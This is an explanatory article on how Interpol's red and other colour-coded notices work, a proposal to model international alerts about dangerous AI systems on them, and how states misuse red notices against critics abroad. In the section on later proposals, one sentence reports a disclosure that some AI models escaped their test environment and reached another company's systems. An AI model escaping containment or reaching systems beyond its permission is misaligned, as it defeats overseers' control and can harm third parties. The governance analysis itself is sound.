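# Interpol and its red notices as a model for international action on AI misuse

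## How Interpol and its notices work

The International Criminal Police Organization (Interpol) is an intergovernmental body through which the police forces of 196 countries exchange information and ask one another for help. It was founded in 1923 as the International Criminal Police Commission and adopted its present constitution in 1956. Its best-known instrument is the red notice, a request to police worldwide to locate and provisionally arrest a wanted person. The red notice is one of several colour-coded alerts, and people outside policing have recently taken an interest in this system as a possible model for international warnings about dangerous AI systems.

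Kaşlı, who translated Interpol's data rules into Turkish, notes that the organization lacks the powers of arrest, detention and search that national police forces hold. It has a communications network, databases and an office that checks what goes into them. Each member country runs a National Central Bureau, usually inside its national police, which deals with Interpol and with the other bureaus. The General Secretariat, the permanent staff in Lyon, reviews and publishes notices. The General Assembly sits above both, and delegates of the member countries meet there once a year to vote on rules and policy.

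Interpol's *Legal documents* page draws four principles from the constitution: national sovereignty, neutrality, human rights and active cooperation. In 2008 Interpol described its aim as police cooperation even between countries with no diplomatic ties.

Interpol's legal status took decades to settle because police bodies set it up without a conventional founding treaty. The United Nations listed it as a non-governmental organisation in 1949 and reclassified it as intergovernmental only in 1975. Interpol's General Secretariat acknowledges scholars' doubts about this status in its *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to how the organisation applies its constitution, but argues that little room for them remains because states have long treated Interpol as an international organisation.

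### The request

A red notice is legally based on an arrest warrant or court order issued in the country that wants the person, according to Interpol's *International Notices system* (2025). The authorities there pass the case to their National Central Bureau, which applies to Interpol's headquarters in Lyon for the notice.

Interpol's Rules on the Processing of Data (2023), which govern everything the organisation stores and circulates, set the conditions a warrant must meet for a red notice. The offence must be a serious "ordinary-law" crime, such as murder, rape or fraud. The Rules exclude offences based on contested cultural or behavioural norms and offences involving family or private matters. They also exclude private disputes and breaches of administrative rules, unless these are linked to serious or organised crime.

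The case must also meet a penalty threshold. If the person is wanted for trial, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least two years in prison. If the person has already been sentenced, the sentence or what remains of it must be at least six months. The General Secretariat may waive the seriousness and penalty tests if it thinks a case is particularly important to police cooperation.

The bureau must also supply enough data to identify the person. This can be a name, sex and year of birth together with a physical description, fingerprints, a DNA profile or passport details, or it can be a good photograph with some supporting detail. The bureau must summarize the facts, state the charge, the law and the penalty, cite the warrant, and give an assurance that its country will seek extradition, but it does not have to submit the evidence.

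### The review in Lyon and Article 3

Requests go to the Notices and Diffusions Task Force, a team of lawyers, police officers and operational specialists that Interpol created in 2016. Interpol's *Notices and Diffusions Task Force (NDTF) Factsheet* (2023) describes the procedure. Staff first screen each request with software that flags compliance risks. They also consider the politics of the requesting country (such as a recent change of power or a dispute with another member) and any sign that another state has recognised the person as a refugee. If they have doubts, they ask the requesting bureau for more court documents, or ask another bureau why its country once refused to extradite. They then authorise or deny the request. Other members cannot find it in the databases until the task force authorises it.

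Yaron Gottlieb, who directs the task force, said in an Interpol feature on red notices that only about 5% of requests break the rules, most of them for reasons unrelated to politics or human rights. That figure includes only the violations Interpol catches. The reviewers do not weigh evidence or decide guilt, which Interpol leaves to the courts, so a weak prosecution can pass if the paperwork and context look sound.

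Much of the context check applies Article 3 of the constitution, which forbids "any intervention or activities of a political, military, religious or racial character". As early as 1930, the organisation recommended that its wanted notices cover only offences without a political character. In 1951 the General Assembly adopted the predominance test from extradition law. Under this test, members should not send requests about offences that are predominantly political, racial or religious, even if the facts also amount to an ordinary crime. The 1956 constitution added military matters. Interpol says the article is meant to keep the organisation neutral, reflect extradition law and protect individuals from persecution.

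Some offences, such as treason and espionage, count as political by nature, and reviewers normally refuse requests based on them. In mixed cases, reviewers must weigh the political and criminal elements, and the name of the charge rarely decides the outcome. The *Repository* gives the example of a person charged with "undermining State security" who took part in bombing a religious site and killed civilians. Reviewers would usually accept that request because the killing outweighs the political motive. They would usually refuse a request to arrest an opposition leader for "causing mass riots" after a contested election, although rioting can be an ordinary crime. Besides the offence, reviewers consider the person's status, the source of the request, the views of other bureaus and the general context. The Assembly has narrowed the article's reach over time. Guidelines from 1984 allowed Interpol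 to handle terrorism cases, and a 1994 resolution allowed it to handle cases of genocide and war crimes.

Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL and politically motivated Red Notices* (2026) describes a red notice request that Interpol refused. A Bosnian court sought the notice for Milorad Dodik, the Bosnian Serb leader, over an alleged attack on the constitutional order. Serbia protested, and its interior minister's office later announced that Interpol's General Secretariat had found that the request did not comply with Article 3. This account comes from a government that had opposed the request, though the outcome fits the published test. Other governments have obtained red notices against their critics despite the review. People named in Interpol's files can complain to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF), an independent body that can order data deleted.

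### Publication, a match and the decision to arrest

Once the task force approves a request, the General Secretariat publishes the notice and every bureau learns of it the same day. The bureaus pass the data to their own police and border authorities. Most notices stay inside police systems, but a requesting country may ask for a public extract. JURIST's *INTERPOL Red Notices and the Quest to Balance Justice and Geopolitics* reports 6,815 public red notices in February 2024.

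When a border officer checks the wanted person's passport at an airport, the system searches Interpol's databases and returns a match if the details are close enough. It then alerts the General Secretariat and the bureau of the country that made the query, as well as the bureau that entered the data if it has asked for such alerts. The two bureaus check that the information is still accurate, though national law may allow an arrest before they finish.

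The country where the person is found decides what happens next. Under Interpol's Rules, it must report the discovery immediately, within the limits of its own law and treaties, and take any further measures its law permits, such as provisional arrest, monitoring or a restriction on movement. The notice does not authorize measures that the country's law doesn't permit. After an arrest, the requesting country must send its extradition papers within the deadline. When the notice has served its purpose, the requesting bureau withdraws the request and the General Secretariat cancels the notice.

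A red notice is not an international arrest warrant, and members have never agreed on its legal effect. Many treat it as a valid request for provisional arrest, and several extradition treaties name Interpol as a channel for such requests, but other members require a domestic warrant first. *INTERPOL* (2010), a Law Library of Congress comparison of national practice, found that civil-law countries in Europe generally made provisional arrests on the basis of a red notice and a treaty, while Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States did not. British law has since changed, and IHR Advisors explain that a 2020 Act now lets police arrest someone without a domestic warrant on a red notice from a trusted country, once the National Crime Agency has certified the request.

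The arrest of Sean McGovern shows what these differences mean in practice. McGovern, a senior member of the Irish crime group the Kinahan cartel, fled to Dubai after the 2016 killing of a man linked to a rival gang. Police knew he was there, and for several years he had been the subject of a blue notice, which asks for information about a person. But according to Interpol, the United Arab Emirates recognises red notices and could not legally arrest him without one. Ireland had never requested one, and its authorities wanted to be sure that doing so would not oblige them to arrest people on other countries' notices in future.

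Settling the matter took almost two years of talks in Dubai, Lyon and Dublin. On 10 October 2024 Interpol published Ireland's first red notice, and Dubai police arrested McGovern within the hour. He was extradited about six months later. In March 2026 he was convicted, on a guilty plea, of directing a criminal organisation. A red notice was thus a precondition for arrest in one country but created no duty to arrest in the other.

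### The other colours

Interpol's *About Notices* page lists eight colours and one special notice.

| Notice | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Red | Locate a wanted person and secure their arrest |
| Blue | Gather information on someone's identity, whereabouts or activities for a criminal investigation |
| Green | Warn about a person whose criminal activities may endanger the public |
| Yellow | Find a missing person, or identify someone unable to identify themselves |
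| Black | Identify a dead body |
| Orange | Warn of a serious and imminent threat from a person, object, event or process |
| Purple | Share or seek information on criminals' methods, devices and hiding places |
| Silver | Trace criminal assets |
| Interpol–United Nations Security Council Special Notice | Tell members that a person or entity is under UN sanctions |

Notices of five colours always concern a person, living or dead. Orange and purple notices can concern a thing or a technique, so they are the most similar to a warning about a technology.

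An orange notice warns of an imminent threat that is likely to injure people or seriously damage property. If the threat comes from an object, an event or a way of operating, a national law-enforcement authority must first have assessed it as an imminent threat to public safety, and the request must include enough data to make the alert useful. The conditions for such an alert do not include a warrant or a suspect. Countries that receive an orange notice take "appropriate measures" under their own laws, a phrase that leaves them free to do very little. If the danger remains but is no longer imminent, the General Secretariat may replace the orange notice with a different one after consulting the bureau that requested it.

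Purple notices describe how offenders worked, what they used and where they hid things, or request information from other countries that might solve a case. If the investigation is over, the method must be known in detail and be either complex or unlike those already on record for similar offences. The notice must also aim to prevent a repetition and include enough detail for police elsewhere to recognise the pattern. If the investigation is still open, the offences must be serious and point to a specific method or device, and the notice must include enough data for a match.

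Speed matters more for these warnings than for a red notice, so members can immediately see the data in a request for a notice of any colour except red, with a caution that the review is incomplete. The task force can block the data if a doubt arises. The General Secretariat may also publish an alert on its own initiative if whoever supplied the data consents.

Members have made little use of purple or orange notices, at least on Interpol's figures for 2013: 8,857 red notices, 102 purple and 43 orange. The figures are old, but they suggest that Interpol's experience is overwhelmingly with alerts about people.

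### Diffusions

Instead of seeking a notice, a country can use a diffusion, a request for cooperation that its National Central Bureau sends directly to the bureaus it chooses. Interpol records the request in its databases but does not publish a notice. Diffusions serve much the same purposes as notices and use the same colours. The Interpol Rules require a bureau to use a diffusion when it wants to limit who sees a request, or when the request does not qualify for a notice. Diffusions totalled 21,183 in 2013, more than all notices combined.

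The two routes differ most in timing. A red notice reaches other countries only after the review, while a diffusion seeking someone's arrest reaches its recipients by email before the review has finished, with a warning that the General Secretariat has not authorised it. If the task force then rejects the diffusion, Interpol informs the recipients and asks them to update their national databases. They already have the person's name by then, and Interpol depends on each of them to make the correction.

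### How a new colour is made

Only the General Assembly can create a category of notice, and if the notice involves personal data, the Assembly must first get the CCF's opinion. A new category of diffusion needs only the approval of the Executive Committee, a smaller governing body. The Assembly can also delete categories. *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Assembly deleted the stolen work of art notice, which had fallen out of use once Interpol opened its art database to the public.

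The Silver Notice is the first new colour of notice in more than twenty years. NGM's *Interpol publishes first silver notice* traces the idea to the Assembly of 2015. Nine years later, in Glasgow, the members approved a pilot (Interpol, *Silver Notice*). Interpol published the first Silver Notice on 10 January 2025, when Italy asked for information on the assets of a senior mafia figure (Interpol, 2025).

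According to White & Case's *Interpol's first Silver Notice*, the 52 countries in the pilot split a quota of 500 notices equally, could request only non-coercive measures and could not have extracts published online. So a country could use a Silver Notice to ask where a yacht or a bank account was, but not to request its seizure. Participation later grew to 81 countries.

On 1 December 2026 Interpol (2026) announced from Hong Kong that the Assembly had voted unanimously to make the Silver Notice permanent. LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that the pilot produced more than 300 Silver Notices and diffusions, concerning assets worth US$2.5 billion. That figure is the value of the property under investigation, not the amount any country has recovered.

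## The proposal for international alerts about dangerous AI systems

Interpol's notices mostly concern people, but a 2023 working paper by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, *Multilateral Coordination for the Proactive Governance of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a new international body that could issue "red notice" alerts about AI systems. Gutierrez was a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos for the Institute for Law & AI, the alerts would warn people around the world about the dangers of a particular AI system. Unlike Interpol's red notices, they would not ask police to arrest anyone.

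### The problem and the threshold

AI crosses borders easily, but governments mostly act within their own. In *Coordination, Cooperation, Urgency*, a commentary for an engineering federation's report on generative AI, Gutierrez (2024) writes that over 190 national jurisdictions must each manage the risks, and that there is no clear solution for governing them together. A country that acts alone can patch a problem at home but cannot stop it from spreading. Every country is vulnerable, including those that build no AI, and any of them may unknowingly host a dangerous system or part of its supply chain.

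A country may host a dangerous AI system without knowing it, which is probably the best reason to look at Interpol. A fugitive can turn up at any airport, so a red notice goes to all 196 members and not only to the countries where police expect to find the person. A dangerous AI system can be just as hard to locate. Its developer may be in one country, the data centre in another and the users in dozens more, and the first government to discover the danger may have poor relations with several of the others. Interpol's network lets police exchange warnings even when their governments are hostile to each other. Gutierrez wants cooperation on AI to work the same way, regardless of a country's political system or ideology.

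Interpol also demands relatively little of its members, because it circulates information and leaves coercion to national authorities. Governments might accept alerts on those terms sooner than foreign inspectors in their data centres. Research on institutional design also gives some general support for borrowing from an existing organisation. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024), a set of lecture slides, cites work by Reinsberg and Westerwinter on states' tendency to model new international bodies on older ones with overlapping members and tasks, since copying reduces uncertainty and lowers the cost of setting up.

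Gutierrez would limit the body that issues alerts to "shared large-scale high-risk harms" that AI systems cause directly or indirectly. His reasons are largely political. Countries with very different needs and capabilities will act together only on an issue they recognise as common, he argues, and a high threshold keeps the agenda narrow. It would presumably exclude a hiring tool that discriminates in one country but cover a system that helped criminals attack hospitals in many countries. The threshold applies to specialised systems as well as general-purpose ones.

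The commentary does not set a threshold for "large-scale". Interpol's two-year minimum for red notices relies on national criminal codes, which already rank offences by sentence. No comparable ranking exists for harms from AI, so someone would have to create one or judge each case separately.

### Identifying, coordinating and enforcing

Gutierrez gives the international effort three tasks. It would identify how AI systems cause harms above the threshold, including harms that have not yet happened. It would coordinate responses, which could range from requesting voluntary standards as a precaution to imposing compulsory rules for an existing problem. It would also enforce what its members agreed, either directly or by certifying and deputising public institutions and private parties in each jurisdiction.

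An AI system alert fits best with the work of identifying risks, though it could help with the rest. It would identify for governments the system to look for and, once members had agreed on a rule, could also identify a developer who was breaking it. The deputised institutions would somewhat resemble Interpol's National Central Bureaus, since they would connect an international office with the authorities that can act in each country.

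Gutierrez wants an organisation with compulsory rules that can require action. Interpol's powers are much weaker, since even a red notice does not oblige any member to make an arrest. Interpol is therefore a much better precedent for his proposed alert than for the organisation as a whole.

### The organs of the proposed body

According to LawAI's summary, the design has a political side, a technical side and a route of appeal. On the political side, a forum of member states takes decisions by supermajority, so no single government could veto one. This is a reasonable way to address a problem the review describes elsewhere, that organisations which wait for agreement among a very broad membership tend to move slowly and settle for the minimum every member will accept. The supermajority rule would not resolve what happens when an outvoted state refuses to comply, which is a serious gap if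 that state is home to a leading developer.

The technical side of the proposal includes an external board of experts. Gutierrez refers to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, and the board is most likely where it influenced the proposal. But the IPCC tries to stay out of policy, and its reports do not single out a company's product. Experts whose findings could lead to an alert within days would face more direct pressure from governments and developers than IPCC scientists do.

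A permanent secretariat does the technical and liaison work, drawing on what the review calls "an information and enforcement network", and can issue red notice alerts. This arrangement clearly resembles Interpol's General Secretariat and national bureaus. Interpol's lawyers and police officers check whether a country's request complies with the rules, but they do not weigh the evidence, because a national court or prosecutor has already looked at the case. An AI secretariat, however, would usually have no court order to rely on, so it or the expert board would have to decide whether the system was dangerous.

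Developers could challenge an alert before an arbitration board, which would also hear complaints from member states. Gutierrez cites the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a precedent for handling disputes. Only governments can bring cases over trade rules there, so a private company must persuade its government to take up its complaint. Gutierrez's board would hear developers directly, which makes it more like Interpol's CCF, where individuals can file their own complaints. The comparison suggests that the board would matter a great deal, since a developer could lose customers and investors as soon as an alert appeared, regardless of what the arbitrators decided months later.

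LawAI's outline does not specify what evidence would justify an alert, whether a member state would have to request it, whether the public would see it, or what recipients would have to do. More generally, the review concludes that proposals for AI institutions seldom develop the specific attributes an organisation would need to work.

### Who would join, and when

In his commentary, Gutierrez argues that multilateral action should exclude no state. Enforcement depends on wide participation because the effects of AI often cross borders, and a dangerous system could operate in a state that had not joined. He recognises that states would join for different reasons and recommends incentives both for countries that shape the technology and for those that mainly bear its risks. He does not specify these incentives, but early warning would itself benefit a government that cannot test advanced models.

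Universal membership takes time, and Gutierrez expects any system to take years to set up. He therefore accepts that an influential group of countries may begin without the rest. The group could include states that lead in commercial AI deployment, hardware manufacturing, workforce education or regulation. In the long term, he wants the United Nations to take over, as the only organisation with universal representation.

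Interpol's history gives this sequence some support. The organization began as a project of police bodies, and the UN classified it as intergovernmental only decades later. According to LawAI's review, the WTO also grew out of a looser arrangement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. But both examples took decades, and the review also describes a risk in starting with a small group. Its members can agree faster because they already think alike, but states left out at the start may reject the result, and the argument over whom to invite, especially China, can make the negotiations fail.

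The January 2024 commentary keeps the threshold and the body's tasks but does not mention Interpol, red notices or an arbitration board. Its closest equivalent to an alert is a duty to "proactively inform stakeholders on potential risks". Gutierrez may have left out the other details because the piece is short, and he does not retract the earlier design. Still, his case for coordination does not depend on Interpol, since a reader could accept everything in the commentary and prefer a different way of sending warnings.

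Later that year, he and Maas wrote *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* with 22 others for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024). Scientific assessment is closer to the IPCC's work than to Interpol's.

### Two places in one classification

Writers had proposed many new AI institutions by the end of 2023. LawAI's review, by Maas and Villalobos, sorts these ideas into seven models according to what the institution would do. It covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, 35 examples that other writers commonly cite, and 24 promising examples that writers had rarely explored.

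| Model | What the institution does | Examples already in use in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared knowledge of a problem | IPCC |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on how to respond | G7, G20 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and standards | WTO, International Civil Aviation Organization |
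| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents the spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives early warning and coordinates the reaction to incidents | Financial Stability Board, Interpol's red notice |
| International joint research | Pools scientific work among states | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
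| Distribution of benefits and access | Shares a technology with those who lack it | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

*International AI Institutions* discusses Gutierrez's proposed body as a whole under enforcement, among many proposals for an "IAEA for AI", and treats the red notice as an example of emergency response. The Legal Priorities Project, as the institute was then called, announced the review with a summary table that lists his "Multilateral AI governance initiative" under enforcement but leaves Interpol out of the emergency-response row.

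The split arises partly from sorting by function, since an organisation with several functions does not fit neatly into one row. It also shows that the purpose of an AI system alert is unclear. An alert meant as an emergency warning has to reach many governments quickly, even while some facts are uncertain. If the alert is instead a step in enforcing a rule, it is closer to an accusation, and the developer can fairly ask for evidence and a hearing first. The arbitration board suggests that Gutierrez had enforcement at least partly in mind.

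Interpol holds back a red notice until its review is complete but lets members see a request for an orange notice at once. Gutierrez chose the red notice as his model, although it is slower and more accusatory, and alerts about dangerous AI systems may often need the speed of an orange notice.

Maas and Villalobos recommend more research on institutions that mix functions and sketch four combinations, such as a regulator that also monitors compliance. None of the four combines enforcement with emergency response, so the review offers little guidance on whether that mixture would work. Carnegie Endowment (2024) favoured a looser arrangement of several institutions with different memberships, and expected governments to adapt existing organisations more often than build new ones. Under that approach, a warning service and an enforcement agency could remain separate.

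### Interpol in later surveys and proposals

Few later works cite Interpol as a model for AI, and Gutierrez's proposal appears to be the only prominent one built around its notices. The clearest later mention is in Maas's April 2024 slides, which list the red notice and the World Health Organization's declaration of an international health emergency as precedents for early warning. Maas credits the Interpol example to Gutierrez, but uses the Financial Stability Board as the example of an emergency-response institution.

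In the same month, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, assessed 17 models for AI institutions from a human rights perspective. Their list includes the IPCC and the WTO's dispute settlement, both of which Gutierrez uses, but omits Interpol. This was a missed opportunity, because Interpol's power to circulate accusations against individuals raises human rights questions that most of the other institutions do not. They probably omitted Interpol because they took their models from a UN advisory body's interim report and earlier academic publications, which were unlikely to include an idea with only one advocate.

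Other collections of precedents are similar. Microsoft's volume of institutional analogies has chapters on civil aviation, particle physics, nuclear energy, climate science and financial regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists much the same precedents, adds health partnerships and arms control, and refers readers to Maas and Villalobos for a survey of proposed institutions. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced by a group with Chinese and British co-leads, draws lessons from six international organisations, which do not include Interpol. It uses the World Health Organization as its example for early warning and rapid information-sharing.

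The idea of cross-border warnings has spread more widely than the Interpol analogy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, calls for common categories of incident, reliable identification of models and cross-border safety notifications. Identification matters because a warning is of little use if its recipients cannot tell which system it refers to. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes a standard, machine-readable description of each system's risks, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as its model. Countries would describe risks in the same format while keeping their own legal limits.

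*The World Needs a 'Global Ai Cop' Before It Is Too Late* (allAfrica, 2026), a column by Darren Wilkins, uses the language of policing but compares its proposed authority to the IAEA rather than Interpol. Wilkins admits the analogy is imperfect. The authority would set minimum standards, coordinate incident reports and investigate major failures. One of his reasons for proposing it is OpenAI's disclosure that some of its models had escaped their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

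Governments have recently moved closer to the kind of organisation Gutierrez had in mind. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their statement also urged shared incident reporting (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In October around 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to establish a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*,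 2026). This is roughly the order Gutierrez recommended, with a group of states speaking first and the UN then seeking wider agreement.

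## How states have misused red notices, and Interpol's defence

Interpol's rules forbid political requests, but a government can present a political case as fraud, tax evasion or another ordinary crime. The reviewers in Lyon do not weigh the evidence, and they initially presume that the requesting country acted in good faith. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), a study for the US organisation Freedom House, calls this presumption a core vulnerability because it also benefits governments with poor human rights records.

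Researchers recorded 126 incidents in 2025 in which governments physically attacked, detained or deported critics abroad. Interpol alerts played a part in at least 11 of them. Red Notice Monitor, a blog by the defence lawyers Ben Keith and Rhys Davies, calls that number a serious understatement, since researchers rarely hear about a refused visa or a closed bank account.

### Political cases, ordinary charges

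Igor Pestrikov was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium producer that the state wanted to nationalise. In June 2022 the Russian authorities accused him of abetting the misappropriation of funds, and he fled to France. Russia then sent a diffusion seeking his arrest. According to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*, Pestrikov complained to the CCF and learned seven months later, in April 2024, that it had removed the request. Its officers had found the Russian information "formulaic" and the case mostly political. By then he had spent nearly two years unable to leave France. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents*, citing the BBC, reports that he could not rent a flat and that his bank accounts were frozen.

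Pestrikov was a businessman, which is not unusual for a target of red notice misuse. Bromund (2025) explains in *How the Abuse of Interpol Contributes to Transnational Repression* that Interpol treats a case as political if political or other corrupt motives drive it, whatever the target's profession. Much of the misuse therefore targets people who have never held office or led a protest.

Red notices usually harm people before any hearing. Border officers may detain or turn back the person named in a notice as soon as they scan the person's passport, and many European hotels scan passports too. Companies that screen customers for large banks read Interpol's public list, so a bank may close the account of someone on it. A government can sometimes get the same result just by announcing that it has obtained a notice. In the United States, officials may oppose an asylum claim by arguing that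 the notice shows a serious crime, although the notice rests only on the accusing government's word.

Cancelling a red notice does not necessarily end the harm, because Interpol has no power to free a detainee. Moroccan police detained Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from China, at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a Chinese red notice. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that Interpol cancelled the notice the next month, but Morocco held him for 43 months.

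### The arrest of Yassir Arman

Some governments make little effort to hide the political motive behind a charge. Yassir Arman leads a Sudanese opposition party and belonged to a civilian coalition that declared itself neutral in the war between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. In September 2024 the attorney general of the army-led government said he would pursue the coalition's leaders for collaborating with the paramilitaries, according to Sudan Tribune's *Kenya detains Sudanese politician Arman on Interpol request* (2025). The red notice against Arman followed in January 2025, according to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper.

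On 5 March 2025 Arman flew from Addis Ababa to Nairobi, where he was due to meet Western diplomats. Immigration officers detained him at the airport shortly before 2 p.m., and the Kenyan police's Interpol unit then held him. Nation.Africa's *Why Sudan junta issued a red notice to an opposition figure* reports that the Sudanese request cited terrorism, sedition, incitement and crimes against the state. Arman told the officers that the case was purely political, and he contacted Kenyan officials and friends. At about 9 p.m. the unit let him go to a hotel but kept his travel documents. He got them back after officials from the president's office and the foreign ministry called the next morning, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudanese pro-democracy leader Arman released after brief detention in Kenya* (2025).

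Much of this account comes from Arman and his party, whose statement Darfur24 published, but the charges alone should have worried Interpol's reviewers. Sedition and crimes against the state resemble the offences they normally refuse as political by nature. The reviewers may have approved the request because of the terrorism charge, since Interpol has handled terrorism cases for decades. They should also have considered that the request came from a military government in a civil war, seeking the arrest of a civilian opponent.

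Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan credit the Kenyan authorities with recognising within a day that the notice was political. The credit is fair, but Arman's contacts in Nairobi probably helped, and a less prominent exile might have waited much longer. Kenya is not a reliable refuge either, since its police had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition leader Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in November 2024. The release also did not cancel the notice, so officers in another country could still have arrested Arman.

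### The documents leaked in 2026

On 26 January 2026 the French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC published findings from thousands of internal Interpol files that a whistleblower had given them. According to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, the files include confidential reports, letters between national bureaus, memos from supervisors and charts of active notices by country. Interpol does not publish that breakdown.

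Interpol's press office said that about 86,000 red notices were active and that fewer than 10% of them were public. These figures did not come from the leak. They are consistent with the 6,815 public notices in February 2024, which would be about 8% of the total.

In September 2024 Russia had the most active red notices, with 4,817, followed by Peru with 4,457 and Tajikistan with 3,493. Russia also had 5,240 diffusions seeking arrests. A high count is not evidence of misuse, because a country may have many fugitives or use Interpol heavily. But Tajikistan, with only around ten million people, had nearly three-quarters as many notices as Russia, and Disclose found that the Tajik government pursues dissidents abroad with false terrorism charges. Of the 30 countries with the most notices, 21 were not democracies.

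In 2024 at least 322 people persuaded the CCF to remove their files. Amnesty International's *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026) notes that Russia drew more complaints than any other country and lost more of them. Nearly half of 194 Russian cases failed to meet Interpol's standards in 2024. Disclose describes the 194 in one article as files that the CCF reviewed and in another as people who complained, so it is unclear which were counted. If every failed case led to a removal, Russia would account for roughly three in ten of the 322.

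These cases arose although Interpol had tightened its checks on Russia. In March 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine, it announced that headquarters would have to approve every Russian diffusion as well as every red notice. Three months later it extended the checks to Russian police emails. Even so, Interpol approved 90% of Russian requests under the new checks, according to BBC figures cited by Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan. Of 14 Russian requests that Interpol blocked between January and April 2024, seven targeted judges of the International Criminal Court and its prosecutor, a year after the court had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin.

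Both outlets report that Interpol relaxed the checks in 2025, months after an internal memo described "flagrant violations" by Russia. It is unclear how far Interpol relaxed them, because Disclose writes in one place that it lifted the measures and in another that it eased them. A memo from April 2025 also still lists Russia among six countries under close monitoring. Turkey was under no such measures, although its share of non-compliant requests was higher than most countries', according to a memo from January 2025. Interpol told the BBC that some of the accusations contained factual errors or reflected misunderstandings of how it and the CCF work.

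### Tools with fewer checks

The leaked emails show that a bureau can also look for someone by asking its counterpart in another country directly. In February 2023 the Moscow bureau asked Germany and Armenia to search their population, immigration and criminal registers for Armen Aramyan. It did not mention that he was a journalist in exile who had founded a student publication and covered protests in support of Alexei Navalny. The Turkish bureau answered similar requests with detailed information about two prominent opponents of Putin. One of those exchanges took place while Russia was under the extra checks.

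Such a message does not ask for an arrest and may never become a notice that the person could challenge. Interpol's members have made these messages harder to supervise. In 2024 the General Assembly barred the General Secretariat from reading direct messages between bureaus unless it is copied in or learns of a possible violation. It placed a similar limit on the CCF in November 2025, two months before the leak appeared. Bromund and colleagues argue that the messages are now effectively free from oversight. Members were exchanging more than 28 million a year by 2021, so nobody could read them all. But under these rules neither body can even inspect a sample for misuse.

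States can misuse Interpol's other databases too. In August 2024 police on the Albanian-Greek border arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, because Belarus had reported her car as stolen. Interpol later removed 83 Belarusian vehicles from the database. Keith expects states to misuse the Silver Notice as well, which is easier to obtain than a red notice and, in his view, harder to remove. A bank that learns of the inquiry may freeze the account even if nobody has requested a seizure.

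### How common is misuse?

The 322 removals equal about 0.4% of the 86,000 active red notices, but many of the remaining notices may also be unsound. The CCF mostly hears from people who discover an alert and complain, and most red notices are secret. Others know about the alert but cannot afford a lawyer. The two numbers also count different things. The 322 are people whose files the CCF removed in one year, possibly including files on diffusions, while the 86,000 are notices that accumulated over many years.

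The success rate of complaints has the opposite bias. Red Notice Monitor collected the CCF's annual figures and found that between 37% and 65% of the data the CCF reviewed broke the rules, with 53% in 2023. The rate among all notices is probably much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain, but the blog treats these figures as a sign that more than half of notices may be improper. Elsewhere, the blog also wrongly treats the gap between the 90% approval rate for Russian requests and the roughly 50% success rate of complaints as a measure of error. The first percentage covers all Russian requests and the second only those that someone challenged. To measure misuse properly, an independent team would have to review a random sample of notices, including the secret ones.

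The task force that reviews requests has 45 people. In 2023 there were 12,260 red notices and 11,709 diffusions seeking arrests, or about 530 per person. The team also screens blue notices, handles requests that it refuses and re-examines old files. Software helps with the first screening, and a routine murder case may need little time. But a reviewer has well under half a day for an average case, and will struggle to investigate whether a fraud charge from an unfamiliar court is genuine.

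### Interpol's defence

Interpol argues that few notices are bad and that it catches many of them. In *We should set the record straight on Interpol*, Stock, then Secretary General, reports that Interpol refused or cancelled 483 of 23,716 wanted-person alerts (2%) in 2021 on political or human rights grounds. He calls each case "one too many" and points to the task force's legal review of every request, which he introduced.

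More recent figures suggest a larger problem. In 2024 the task force identified 2,462 red notice and diffusion files that broke the rules for any reason. That would be about 10% if the year's total was close to 2023's, although some of the files were probably old ones the team had rechecked. Both this figure and the 2% include only what Interpol found. A better review could raise either one, so a low rate is weak evidence that the checks work.

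Stock's other argument, that even a repressive government can make a valid and important request, is more convincing. Interpol issued its first notice for Osama bin Laden in 1998 at the request of Libya, then under Muammar Gaddafi. Less than five months later, al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa and killed some 200 people. The notice did not lead to bin Laden's capture, but if Interpol had excluded Libya, its other members would not have received that warning. Red notices also help to catch serious criminals, such as Edgardo Greco, a Calabrian mafia fugitive whom police found in France after 16 years.

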